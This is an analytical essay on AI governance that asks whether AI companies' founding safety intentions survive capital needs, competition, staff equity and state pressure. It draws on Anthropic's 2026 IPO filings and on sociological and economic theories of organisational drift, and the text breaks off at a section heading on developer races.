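# Good intentions and institutional incentives in AI governance

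## The question and its terms

AI governance is the body of laws, company rules and working habits that determines who may build and release artificial intelligence systems, on what conditions, and who can stop them. A few firms, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable systems, called frontier models, and make most decisions about safety and release themselves. Several of these firms were founded by people who said they wanted to protect the public from the technology they were building. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and in October 2026 they were still describing it to prospective shareholders as "a deeply values-driven organization", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

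Both companies adopted unusual legal structures to bind themselves to their purpose. Observers disagree about whether good intentions can survive a company's need for capital, its competitors, the wealth of its staff and the power of the state. They also disagree about whether any structure can stop control from returning to the people who usually have it. In this debate, good intent means a sincere aim among founders or staff to put public benefit or safety before profit or power when these aims conflict. A structural force is a pressure that comes from an organisation's position (its funding, rivals, owners and the laws it operates under) and would act on whoever held its posts.

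Good intentions and institutional incentives usually conflict over scheduling. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a company that has promised customers a new model and reserved the computing capacity to run it. The safety team wants more tests, but the sales team wants to release the model, and the chief financial officer foresees a revenue shortfall that quarter. They all endorsed responsible AI when it was a mission statement, but now someone has to take responsibility for missing a revenue target. Sharma notes that at Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead.

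### Why a delay is expensive

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as specialised chips process enormous quantities of data. Training can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company then needs more chips to run the finished model for customers. Computing cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A year earlier, computing had cost twice the company's revenue.

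Anthropic has to reserve much of this capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. By November 2026 its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, totaled $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion was due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its sales from July to September 2026 were about $17 billion, so four such quarters would not quite cover that year's bill. Around 80% of its revenue varies with how much customers use its models, but it owes many of the computing payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

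That makes growth close to a necessity, though not every delay threatens survival. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, pointed out that Anthropic still had most of the money it had ever raised, about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It can probably afford to hold a model back for a few months, but doing so puts at risk the growth it was counting on when it signed the contracts.

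Costs of this kind also explain why companies rather than universities now do the work. In 2014 academic institutions released most machine learning models. Of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022, industry released all but three. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman gives these figures in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security, and adds that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone as the US government allocated in 2021 to all non-defence academic research in AI. He concludes that the people with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it.

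### Who decides in a company

A company's board of directors oversees the business and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and to put the interests they serve ahead of their own. In an ordinary American corporation, those interests belong to the shareholders, who elect the directors and can sue them.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to the organisation's stated purpose, and that typically only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue them over it. Under nonprofit control, such a board controls a business that raises money from investors and pays its staff partly in shares. OpenAI chose this arrangement when donations no longer covered its research. Its investors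 and staff then had a great deal of profit to lose under directors who had no duty to increase it.

Anthropic took another form, the public benefit corporation (PBC). Directors of a PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The form has modest legal force because courts in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, defer to directors on how to strike the balance, and the form gives the people a company harms no right to sue. A PBC's directors therefore run little legal risk, including from shareholders, whether they put safety first or last.

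Voting power need not match ownership either. A company can issue classes of shares that carry many votes, one vote or none. When Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, the public bought shares with one vote each, while the founders held a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust elects most of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* distinguishes, for small investors, between owning part of a company and controlling its decisions.

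Equity pay means pay in shares, or in options to buy them. Young companies use it because they have little cash and the staff they need are scarce and can ask for high pay. It also changes what staff want, because an employee with only a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, whereas one with shares gains from a risky strategy that might multiply their value. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares roughly a year apart. O’Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, used a term from machine learning to describe the result, saying that executives, directors and key employees share the "reward function" of the corporation they are supposed to restrain.

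*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* introduces the term "superstakeholder", which it defines as an employee or supplier whom the company cannot do without and who also holds a large stake in its future profits. It argues that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against pressure from shareholders but remained exposed to pressure from staff and suppliers. Its example is November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days. The chapter's reconstruction of those days is openly speculative, but it doesn't need the reconstruction to make its general point that people who can leave and also have a fortune at stake have more leverage than people who only hold shares.

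### Four control patterns

A control pattern is a recurring answer to the question of who finally decides. Four of them cover most of the cases.

Investor control means that those who fund a company make its decisions, through votes, board seats or the threat to withhold the next round of funding. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies, spread their money widely in the hope that one or two investments will pay for the rest, so they tend to favour bold strategies over careful ones.

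Insider control means that founders, managers or staff make the final decisions. Anthropic's founders can decide general shareholder votes as long as they stay united. Whether this protects a mission depends on the insiders staying committed to it, because outsiders have few ways to correct them.

Suppliers and large customers can have control over a company without holding any votes. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic rents computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and it warned investors that the big cloud companies also compete with it and could favour their own models in pricing or access to capacity. Two customers accounted for a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

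Finally, the state can forbid or compel actions by AI companies, or refuse to buy from them. In 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a national security risk and barred it as a supplier after the company refused to lift restrictions on military use of its technology, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

This is a working classification for comparing cases, and its categories overlap. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier. Google invests in Anthropic, sells it computing and competes with it. Different parties can also control different decisions. Founders may choose the research programme while a cloud company's delivery dates determine when a model can go on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their purposes in the name of the public, but the classification includes the public only through the state.

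### Three claims about values

Suppose the people in Sharma's meeting are all sincere. People who doubt that this will help often run together three different claims.

The strong claim is that staff values make no difference to outcomes, so that different people in the same posts would release the same models with the same safeguards, perhaps after some delay. The closest idea in AI safety research comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), which tells stories of human extinction that no single person, company or machine causes. Critch's definition covers processes "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process", such as wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, described it as a case where roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major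 decisions better than particular agents do. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) had already treated structure as a separate source of danger, alongside accident and misuse. These ideas are weaker than the strong claim. A process that is "not particularly sensitive" to its agents may still be somewhat sensitive to them, and one that is robust across a whole economy may still allow a single firm a good deal of choice.

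The bounded claim is that values matter, but only within limits that structure sets. A committed safety team might win another month of testing but have no chance of winning a year. Most people who have worked in an organisation will find this plausible, but any outcome fits the claim unless somebody states the limits beforehand. The useful version ties the limits to things one can measure, such as cash in hand, the lead over the nearest rival, or the votes needed to remove a director.

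The selection claim is that organisations that act on costly values shrink or vanish, leaving their industry to those that do not. This can happen without anyone becoming less sincere. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the mechanism for AI. Staff who doubt the dangers can take better pay at a "dirty" company, one that profits by leaving others to bear the harm it causes, and investors who doubt them can move their capital there too. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic applies this reasoning to itself, expecting to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems come to do much of the work of building their successors, and intending to slow down only if the whole industry does.

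The bounded and selection claims can both be true. Values can shape each company for a time while competition removes the companies they slow down. But selection works only where good values put a company at a net disadvantage. If customers pay more for a model they can trust, careful firms may grow faster. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-first company, and its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. This growth counts against a simple version of the selection claim. A defender could reply that Anthropic has not yet acted on any value that would hurt its ability to compete.

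### Telling intent from structure

One way to separate the claims is to follow the same people through different structures. If a research team becomes more cautious when it moves from a listed company to a nonprofit and less cautious when it moves back, the structure explains the change. The founders of Anthropic, who had worked at OpenAI, are an imperfect test because they chose to leave and then entered the same market with the same need for chips.

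The reverse comparison puts different people under the same structure. For example, a new chief executive may take over while the owners, funding and rivals stay the same, or two companies with similar finances may have founders with opposite convictions. The leaders' decisions should differ little if the strong claim is right, and to a limited extent if the bounded claim is. But boards and investors pick leaders who suit them, so successive leaders may make similar decisions because they are similar people.

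Neither comparison can test the selection claim. To test it, a researcher has to follow a whole population of organisations over years, including the ones that failed, because studying only the survivors cannot show what happened to the rest.

Cases where intent and incentive conflict are the most informative. They are rarer than they look, since a safer product is often also a better one to sell. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that in 2026 Anthropic delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month and warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The delay set the company back, but it was meant to protect the model and the company's intellectual property from theft, which a firm with no interest in the public good would also want.

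A sharper conflict came in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for an industry-wide slowdown when three sources told Reuters that the company was considering releasing a new model before its listing to counter OpenAI's momentum (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Even this is an imperfect test, because Amodei had asked all companies to slow down together and had not promised that Anthropic would do so alone.

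When a company departs from its stated aims, outsiders can explain it in at least three ways. A critic's post, which *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then releasing models that did. If the accusation is accurate, the leaders may never have meant what they said, they may have honestly come to believe that a safety-minded company does more good at the frontier, or they may have kept their old view but found that they could not raise money with a second-best model. Each explanation would lead to the same releases.

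These explanations leave different evidence, though seldom in public. Insincerity should show in private documents that contradict the public ones from the start. An honest change of mind should come with reasons recorded at the time, and should sometimes lead to decisions that cost the company money. If pressure was the cause, behaviour should recover when the pressure lifts. The explanations also overlap, because people under pressure tend to find good reasons for what they have to do anyway. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds no easy answer to whether OpenAI's founders were ever committed to safe development, and describes a blend of social and commercial aims.

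Official language is little help in judging a company's intentions. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the company's prospectus, which also includes a warning that the company could not assure investors of achieving that purpose. Lawyers would insist on that warning whatever the founders believed.

A company's motives can be as hard to judge when it shows restraint as when it doesn't. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, and the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observed that outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from a voluntary pause. The essay also rejects the charge of hypocrisy, arguing that Anthropic had suffered a real loss that spring for one of its safety positions. The quarrel with the Pentagon is similar evidence,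 because insincerity does not easily explain a refusal that loses a company such a large customer, although the refusal may also have helped to keep employees who would otherwise have left.

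## Sociological theories of why organisations drift from their founders' aims

Outsiders cannot read the motives of an organisation's leaders, but this matters less if organisations drift whatever their leaders intend. Sociologists have studied such drift for more than a century, mostly in parties, unions, charities and public agencies, whose founders did not stand to get rich. Some attribute it to the positions that leaders and officials come to hold, others to the organisation's dependence on outside support.

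### Leaders who become indispensable

Robert Michels published the oldest of these theories in 1911. He had been an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. It was the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). Michels wanted to explain why a small group of officials ran a party that stood for equality and democracy.

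Michels (1966), in *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the English edition, begins by arguing that large groups have to delegate, since ten thousand people cannot meet regularly to settle their affairs. At first, members control their delegates closely. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and he could not open wage negotiations until every member had signed a written authority. Any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that each would learn enough to take over the leadership. Such rules work only in small organisations. As parties grew, their delegates had to master tax, foreign policy and parliamentary procedure, while the members had other jobs and could no longer follow what the delegates did.

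Expertise then made leaders hard to dismiss, because the party had no trained replacement for an esteemed leader. Leaders could therefore win arguments by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after a quarrel with ordinary members over the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them.

Leaders also acquired a financial stake in their posts. The party's school in Berlin trained people for paid office, but 40 of its 141 students in 1910–11 had to go back to manual work, so party officials knew that losing their posts could mean the same for them. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, describe how leaders whose income depends on the organisation's survival avoid anything that might provoke the state into disbanding it, and survival gradually replaces the original goal. Michels's summary,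 "Who says organization, says oligarchy", became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

Few people can judge whether a frontier model is safe to release, and many of them work for the company developing it. Michels's theory implies that outside directors or trustees will come to rely on managers for information, reappoint them out of habit, and find during a conflict that they cannot do without them. OpenAI's directors were in that position after they dismissed Sam Altman. Michels also doubted that starting again with better people would help. He observed that socialists often sincerely believed "a new elite of politicians will keep faith better than did the old". Anthropic's founders acted on a similar belief when they left OpenAI.

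The comparison with a party is loose, though. Party members elected their leaders and paid subscriptions, whereas an AI company states its purpose on behalf of a public that has no vote. Tolbert and Hiatt extend Michels's theory to companies by putting shareholders in the members' place. Even that version explains little about Anthropic, because the founders hold a majority of general votes and so did not have to drift into oligarchy. It is an open question whether they will keep the same aims now that they are hard to remove.

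Michels's best-known critics are Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, who studied the International Typographical Union, a printers' union, in *Union Democracy* (1956). The union had two lasting parties, its top offices changed hands fairly often, and its members took an active interest in union politics. According to Tolbert and Hiatt, *Union Democracy* traces this to events in the union's history that had made opposition respectable, and to arrangements that kept it so. Members could force a referendum, and they elected their officers directly rather than through delegates whose votes leaders could secure. Officers were paid little more than printers, so those who were defeated lost little by returning to the trade. Printers also worked odd hours, spent their free time together and talked about the union. Tolbert and Hiatt caution that the case cannot show how much each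 factor contributed.

A single exception reduces Michels's iron law of oligarchy to a tendency, and even Jacobin accepts that the tendency exists. Michels himself ended by asking the milder question of how much democracy is possible at a given moment. Part of the answer comes from the printers' case, and it is discouraging for AI companies. Their staff may share the printers' odd hours and close friendships, but they do not elect the chief executive, no organised opposition stands ready to replace the leadership, and a leader who loses office may give up shares worth a fortune.

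### When the means become the end

Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) explains how an organisation can drift from its founders' aims even without selfish leaders. A large organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it uses salaries, promotions and pensions to reward them for following the rules. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even in unforeseen cases where doing so defeats their purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the law required.

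Safety work at an AI company could drift from its purpose in the same way. If managers judge a team by how many evaluations it completes, the team will run every test on its list and may then approve a model that is dangerous in a way none of the tests covers.

Merton's mechanism, in which means become ends, concerns attachment to procedure. People often apply the phrase to money too, but the mechanism doesn't explain why founders who wanted revenue to pay for safety research later want it for its own sake. Attachment to procedure can even serve the founders' aims, because a safety officer who regards a testing requirement as sacred is hard to persuade to waive it in the week before a launch.

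The March of Dimes comes closer to the popular meaning. This American charity began in the 1930s and mobilised thousands of volunteers to raise money for polio research. By the time scientists found a vaccine in the 1950s, it had a full-time administrative staff, long contracts for its premises and considerable skill in managing volunteers. Its leaders kept it going and turned to birth defects, a much broader problem that was less likely to be solved. Tolbert and Hiatt suspect that leaders' interest in keeping the organisation alive drives most changes of this kind, though this is rarely explicit in the case studies. AI companies are unlikely to face the same crisis, because no single event could complete the purposes they chose. Anthropic's purpose is compatible with both pausing and racing ahead.

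### What supporters get in return

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examines the bargains an organisation makes with outside groups, whereas Michels and Merton looked mainly inside the organisation. The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in one of the poorest regions of the United States. Its leaders believed in working through local institutions and needed local allies, so they handed much of their farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and the colleges' county agents, who had close ties to the better-off farmers.

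Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings potential opponents into its own decision-making to make itself secure. The authority gained defenders in the valley, but the college men and their allies inside it came to shape its policy. It sided with them against other federal agencies that wanted to help poorer farmers or conserve soil, and it gave up an early plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned. Its leaders kept speaking of grass-roots democracy throughout, and Selznick did not treat them as liars.

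*Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis, attributes the authority's early development to conflicts within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". On this view, the authority's character depended more on who won particular fights than on gradual accommodation with interests in the valley.

Michels had also described co-optation, with a different result. When German socialist leaders could not suppress the Young Socialist movement, they took charge of it. They created a central committee with four seats each for the party executive, the trade unions and the young members, so the older men could outvote the young two to one. The Young Socialists had little that their elders needed, unlike the colleges in Tennessee, which had local standing that the authority lacked. So if an AI company invites its critics on to an advisory board, they will probably change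 the company only if they hold something it needs, which is more likely of a cloud supplier or a defence ministry than of an ethicist.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik generalised this kind of exchange in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organisation needs money, materials, staff or permission from others, who can attach conditions to what they supply. Resource dependence is the power this gives the supplier. It grows with the organisation's need for the resource and the supplier's freedom to decide who gets it, and shrinks when the organisation can get the resource elsewhere. In one of their examples, large American defence contractors that relied more on government sales generally took more trouble to answer an inquiry about their efforts to employ women. Selznick's theory partly requires people's beliefs to change, but this one does not, since a manager can comply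 with a demand while thinking it foolish.

This theory fits computing power closely, because AI companies cannot work without it and only a few suppliers can provide it on the scale they need. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect an AI company to yield where its suppliers have a strong preference and to keep its freedom elsewhere. A cloud company that has built data centres for a customer cares a great deal about when the next model goes on sale, and probably much less about how that model answers a medical question. They would also expect managers to try to reduce this dependence, for example by finding second suppliers, merging or lobbying. Anthropic's use of three cloud companies reduces each one's power over it.

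The theory predicts obedience only to those an organisation cannot do without. Anthropic could evidently manage without the Pentagon's money, since its sales from July to September 2026 exceeded those of the whole first half of the year. Its refusal to give way to the Pentagon is therefore consistent with the theory, but doesn't show what it would do if a chip supplier made a similar demand.

### Safety policies and good faith

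Outsiders also supply legitimacy, the general belief that an organisation is doing its work properly. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many organisations adopt departments, job titles and written policies because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. In their example, once laws, unions and public opinion treat safety as a proper business function, companies need safety rules and a safety department to avoid charges of negligence. No-smoking signs serve this purpose "regardless of their enforcement".

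When the structure that outsiders expect interferes with the work, an organisation can't drop it without losing support or follow it to the letter without losing efficiency. It therefore keeps the formal structure but lets actual practice differ from it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers state goals vaguely, leave the work to professionals and avoid collecting data that might embarrass them. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals count the patients they treat and try to ignore how many they cure. Accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies contribute to decoupling because they find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect.

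Decoupling differs from fraud, which makes the theory useful for judging sincere people. People in a decoupled organisation work on the assumption that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Meyer and Rowan say that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent" and may draw out people's best efforts, since committed staff informally fix problems that the official procedures would miss. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do more good or harm. *The New Institutionalism in Organizational Analysis*, a work in the same tradition, lists among the field's recurrent findings that organisations hire experts "not for advice but to signal legitimacy".

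Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. They note that a school's product is much harder to inspect than a car. An AI company has both kinds of output. Customers can tell within a day whether a model writes good code, so market pressure holds the company to its claims about coding. Hardly anyone outside can tell whether a model would help a terrorist or deceive its operators. The theory therefore predicts that managers will tightly control speed, price and skill, but write safety policies in flexible terms, consult safety teams late and be reluctant to let outsiders inspect. It also predicts that the people in those teams will mostly believe in their work.

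A policy that requires an organisation to give something up is evidence against decoupling. Anthropic's delay of a training run to guard against theft is weak evidence, because theft would also have harmed Anthropic. An expensive delay over a danger that threatened only other people would be stronger evidence.

### Why companies in one field grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations are so similar. They used an existing term, isomorphism, for the way organisations come to resemble their surroundings and one another. Max Weber, the sociologist who gave the iron cage its name, had expected competition to drive the spread of bureaucracy. DiMaggio and Powell argue that the state and the professions had replaced competition as the driver. Once managers recognise that their organisations belong to a common field, they make individually sensible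 decisions that leave those organisations nearly identical.

"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three kinds of isomorphism, the process by which organisations in the same field become alike. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by those with power over an organisation, as when manufacturers install the same pollution controls to comply with the same law. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when organisations are uncertain what to do and copy others. In the late nineteenth century, Japan's government modelled its courts and police on those of France and its navy on Britain's, because these were the successful examples available. Normative isomorphism arises through professions, because people who have the same training, read the same journals and move between the same employers tend to see the same solutions.

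DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become more alike when they depend on a central source of resources, when their technology is uncertain and their goals are unclear, and when their staff are professionalised. Frontier AI companies meet all these conditions. They rely on the same few suppliers, there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, and their researchers come from the same graduate programmes and often move between the companies. If DiMaggio and Powell are right, these companies will converge on similar legal forms, safety documents and release practices, however different their founders were. Convergence could also spread safeguards. If the leading company adopts outside testing and customers come to expect it, the others will probably follow.

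Later writers have criticised how readers used the theory more than the theory itself. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that convergence is more common than divergence. They set out to explain convergence where it happens, but their article became so famous that it left readers with a one-sided picture. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, notes that many empirical researchers reversed the argument and treated isomorphism, or similarity between organisations, as the reason practices spread, when it is only one possible result.

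Two AI companies may publish similar safety policies because one copied the other, because a government asked for them, or because each worked out the same answer to the same engineering problem. Copying would leave a trace, such as a company adopting a rival's danger thresholds even though its own models have different strengths.

### Founding conditions and resistance

The theories so far give founders little lasting influence. Arthur Stinchcombe gave them more in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965). He argued that founders build organisations with the technology, labour and law of their time, and that these organisations tend to keep their original form. Later writers call this imprinting. Even a century or more after they began, industries that arose before the modern office employed more unpaid family workers and fewer clerks than industries that came after it. An old form can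 last because it still works well, because people have a stake in it, or because no rival with a better form has appeared.

Stinchcombe's evidence concerned whole industries and the conditions around them. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton applied the idea of imprinting to individual founders in a study of young Silicon Valley technology companies in the 1990s. They found that a founder's original idea of how to employ people still helped to predict, years later, how many managers the company had relative to its staff. This is encouraging for founders, but companies face far less pressure to change that ratio than to break a promise to delay a profitable product. If imprinting applies to AI companies, safeguards that founders write into the company before large investors arrive, and staff they recruit for the mission while pay is still modest, should outlast anything they add later.

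Christine Oliver objected that institutional theorists portrayed organisations as too passive. In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) she set out five responses to outside pressure, running from acquiescence through compromise, avoidance and defiance to manipulation, meaning attempts to change the pressure or its source. She classed decoupling as a form of avoidance. She also proposed conditions for each response, predicting that organisations would resist more when a demand conflicts with their goals, when they depend little on whoever makes it, when the demand's backers cannot enforce it, and when their other supporters want the opposite. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic defied a customer it could do without, on a matter close to its stated purpose.

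Paul DiMaggio made a related criticism of his own tradition in *Interest and Agency in Institutional Theory* (1988), arguing that a theory of how institutions shape organisations cannot explain where the institutions come from. He proposed that new institutions arise when organised people with enough resources see a chance to advance interests they care about. Meyer and Rowan had already given the example of car makers, who helped create the demand for roads and tried to influence the legal standards by which courts would judge their cars.

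Dario Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown fits DiMaggio's description. If slowing down alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, its leaders can try to change the rules for everyone. But that takes money and standing, which an AI company gets by staying near the frontier. Rivals who prefer weaker rules can do the same, and may have more money.

### How much room is left for values

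Pfeffer and Salancik come closest to the strong claim that staff values make no difference. They doubted that replacing managers usually changes much, and thought that leaders often serve as symbols whom an organisation can dismiss when things go badly. Yet they also described managers choosing which dependencies to accept. Their theory supports the strong claim only for decisions on which the supplier of something vital has a firm view and the organisation has no other supplier.

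DiMaggio and Powell also seem to support the view that institutions matter more than individuals' values, since professions supply organisations with nearly interchangeable people. But if AI companies behave alike because they hire people who think alike, then those people's values explain the similarity, and a company that recruited from another profession might behave differently. Meyer and Rowan add that organisations with similar formal structures can differ a good deal in practice, so two AI companies with the same written safety policy may run very different tests.

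The iron law of oligarchy is mostly about who decides, though it sounds like the strongest of the claims about drift. If united leaders nearly always defeat their members, as Michels believed, then the leaders' convictions matter more than anyone else's. To explain drift, he has to add that holding office changes leaders, through habit, status and the fear of losing their income. The printers' union suggests that pay and election rules can weaken that effect.

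Merton, Selznick, and Meyer and Rowan support only the bounded claim. Each also suggests where structure limits what values can do: Merton in cases the rule-makers did not foresee, Selznick in dealings with allies who hold something the organisation needs, and Meyer and Rowan in work that outsiders cannot inspect. Oliver comes closest to stating such limits in advance, since an observer can estimate how much a company depends on a customer before the two quarrel. However, most of the evidence comes from single cases that researchers chose because the drift, or in the printers' case its absence, was so striking. Such cases can show how drift happens but not how often. Researchers tested Michels's theory statistically only later, on wikis.

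Meyer and Rowan offer some unexpected support for the selection claim. They propose that organisations with socially approved structures survive better, regardless of how those structures affect the work. If they are right, competition among AI companies will favour those that have safety departments, whether or not the departments ever stop a release.

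## Economic models of takeover, competition and selection

Sociologists mostly studied organisations that had already drifted and inferred how it happened. Economists instead assume what each person wants and can do, and calculate what follows. Their models can show how much people's values would have to change to alter the result, and the bounded claim needs limits of this kind, stated beforehand. The models cannot show that real companies behave as modelled.

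### Why caring shareholders sell to a careless buyer

In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives should make as much money as possible for a company's owners, within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) reply that shareholders are ordinary people who also care about harm to others. They ask why public companies so often behave as if their owners did not care about such harm.

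In their example, a company can make a "clean" choice that earns $100 and harms no one, or a "dirty" choice that earns $150 but does $60 of damage to outsiders. The clean choice is better for society as a whole, which gains $100 from it and only $90 from the dirty one. When a shareholder feels responsible for harm to others, she gives it a weight, λ, between 0 (she ignores it) and 1 (it counts as much as her own money). She then prefers the clean choice if λ times the damage exceeds the profit she gives up, which here means 60λ > 50, or λ > 5/6.

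Suppose the company has a million shares, with the other figures scaled up to match. Each share is worth $100 while investors expect the company to stay clean. One shareholder owns 100 shares and has a λ of 0.9. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 a share and announces that once he owns more than half the company, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $110. He plans to run the company dirty, which will make each share worth $150.

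She gains by selling whether she expects the bid to succeed or fail. If she expects it to succeed, selling to him brings her $12,000 instead of $11,000. If she expects it to fail, she can still sell at $120 and buy her shares back at $100. Her portion of the damage is $6,000, which she counts as $5,400. But her 100 shares change the outcome only if the other shareholders split almost evenly. If the chance of that is one in 100,000, the damage counts for about five cents in her decision. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bid succeeds even if most of them wanted a clean company.

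A vote changes the calculation because her vote brings her no money unless it decides the result, so she can choose as if the decision were hers alone. The clean company gives her $10,000. The dirty one gives her $15,000, but she counts the damage as a $5,400 loss, which leaves $9,600. She therefore votes for clean, and the company stays clean if people with λ above 5/6 hold most of the votes.

In Hart and Zingales's model, no buyer who cares about the harm reverses a dirty takeover, because they would have to pay $150 million for the dirty company and would then own a clean one worth $100 million. Hart and Zingales assume that people get no lasting satisfaction from harm they have prevented, which may be too pessimistic about some philanthropists. On that assumption, takeovers push companies only from clean to dirty, a pattern they call amoral drift.

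Friedman's followers would answer that companies should earn the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. That works only when shareholders can undo the harm for less than the extra profit. Hart told ProMarket that in 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have paid about $19 million to burn its waste, but instead polluted the Ohio River and caused about $350 million of illness and death. By the rule above, any shareholder with a λ over about 0.05 would have voted to burn the waste, which would have cost someone with half a million dollars spread across the stock market about 19 cents.

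Hart and Zingales point out that the kind of takeover in their model is now rare in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it hard to force out remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many boards also have a "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile purchase so costly that the bidder in effect has to win a vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because directors and fund managers mistakenly believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholders' money.

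### The sale of Twitter

The sale of Twitter to Elon Musk in 2022 illustrates this remaining drift. Musk offered well above the market price. In *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under The Bus*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023) found that Twitter's leaders looked after only its shareholders and themselves in the negotiations, although the company had regularly proclaimed commitments to stakeholders. The shareholders got a vote and approved the deal, as WRAL TechWire reported.

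Hart had expected this. He told ProMarket that Musk's premium was worth only a few cents to most individual shareholders, so they could have voted on whether his ownership would be good for the world. But large fund managers cast most of the votes, and they think their duty to clients is to take the higher price. A shareholder vote may therefore not protect a company's social aims, even when individual investors care about them.

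Twitter's directors may have had little choice. Rejecting the premium would have been "a recipe for litigation", according to the NZ Herald. The National Law Review found their conduct unsurprising, because Delaware law limits how much weight directors can give to stakeholders, and noted that Bebchuk and colleagues don't accuse them of breaking their legal duties. Twitter is an imperfect example of a clean company turning dirty, since people disagreed about whether Musk would improve it.

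No outsider can take over Anthropic in this way while its founders hold a majority of general votes. Its superstakeholders can still press it to put profit first, and Hart's argument about a few cents does not apply to them. After the listing, each of the seven co-founders held shares worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* A safety decision that lowered the share price by 1% would cost each of them about $200 million.

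### A race between developers

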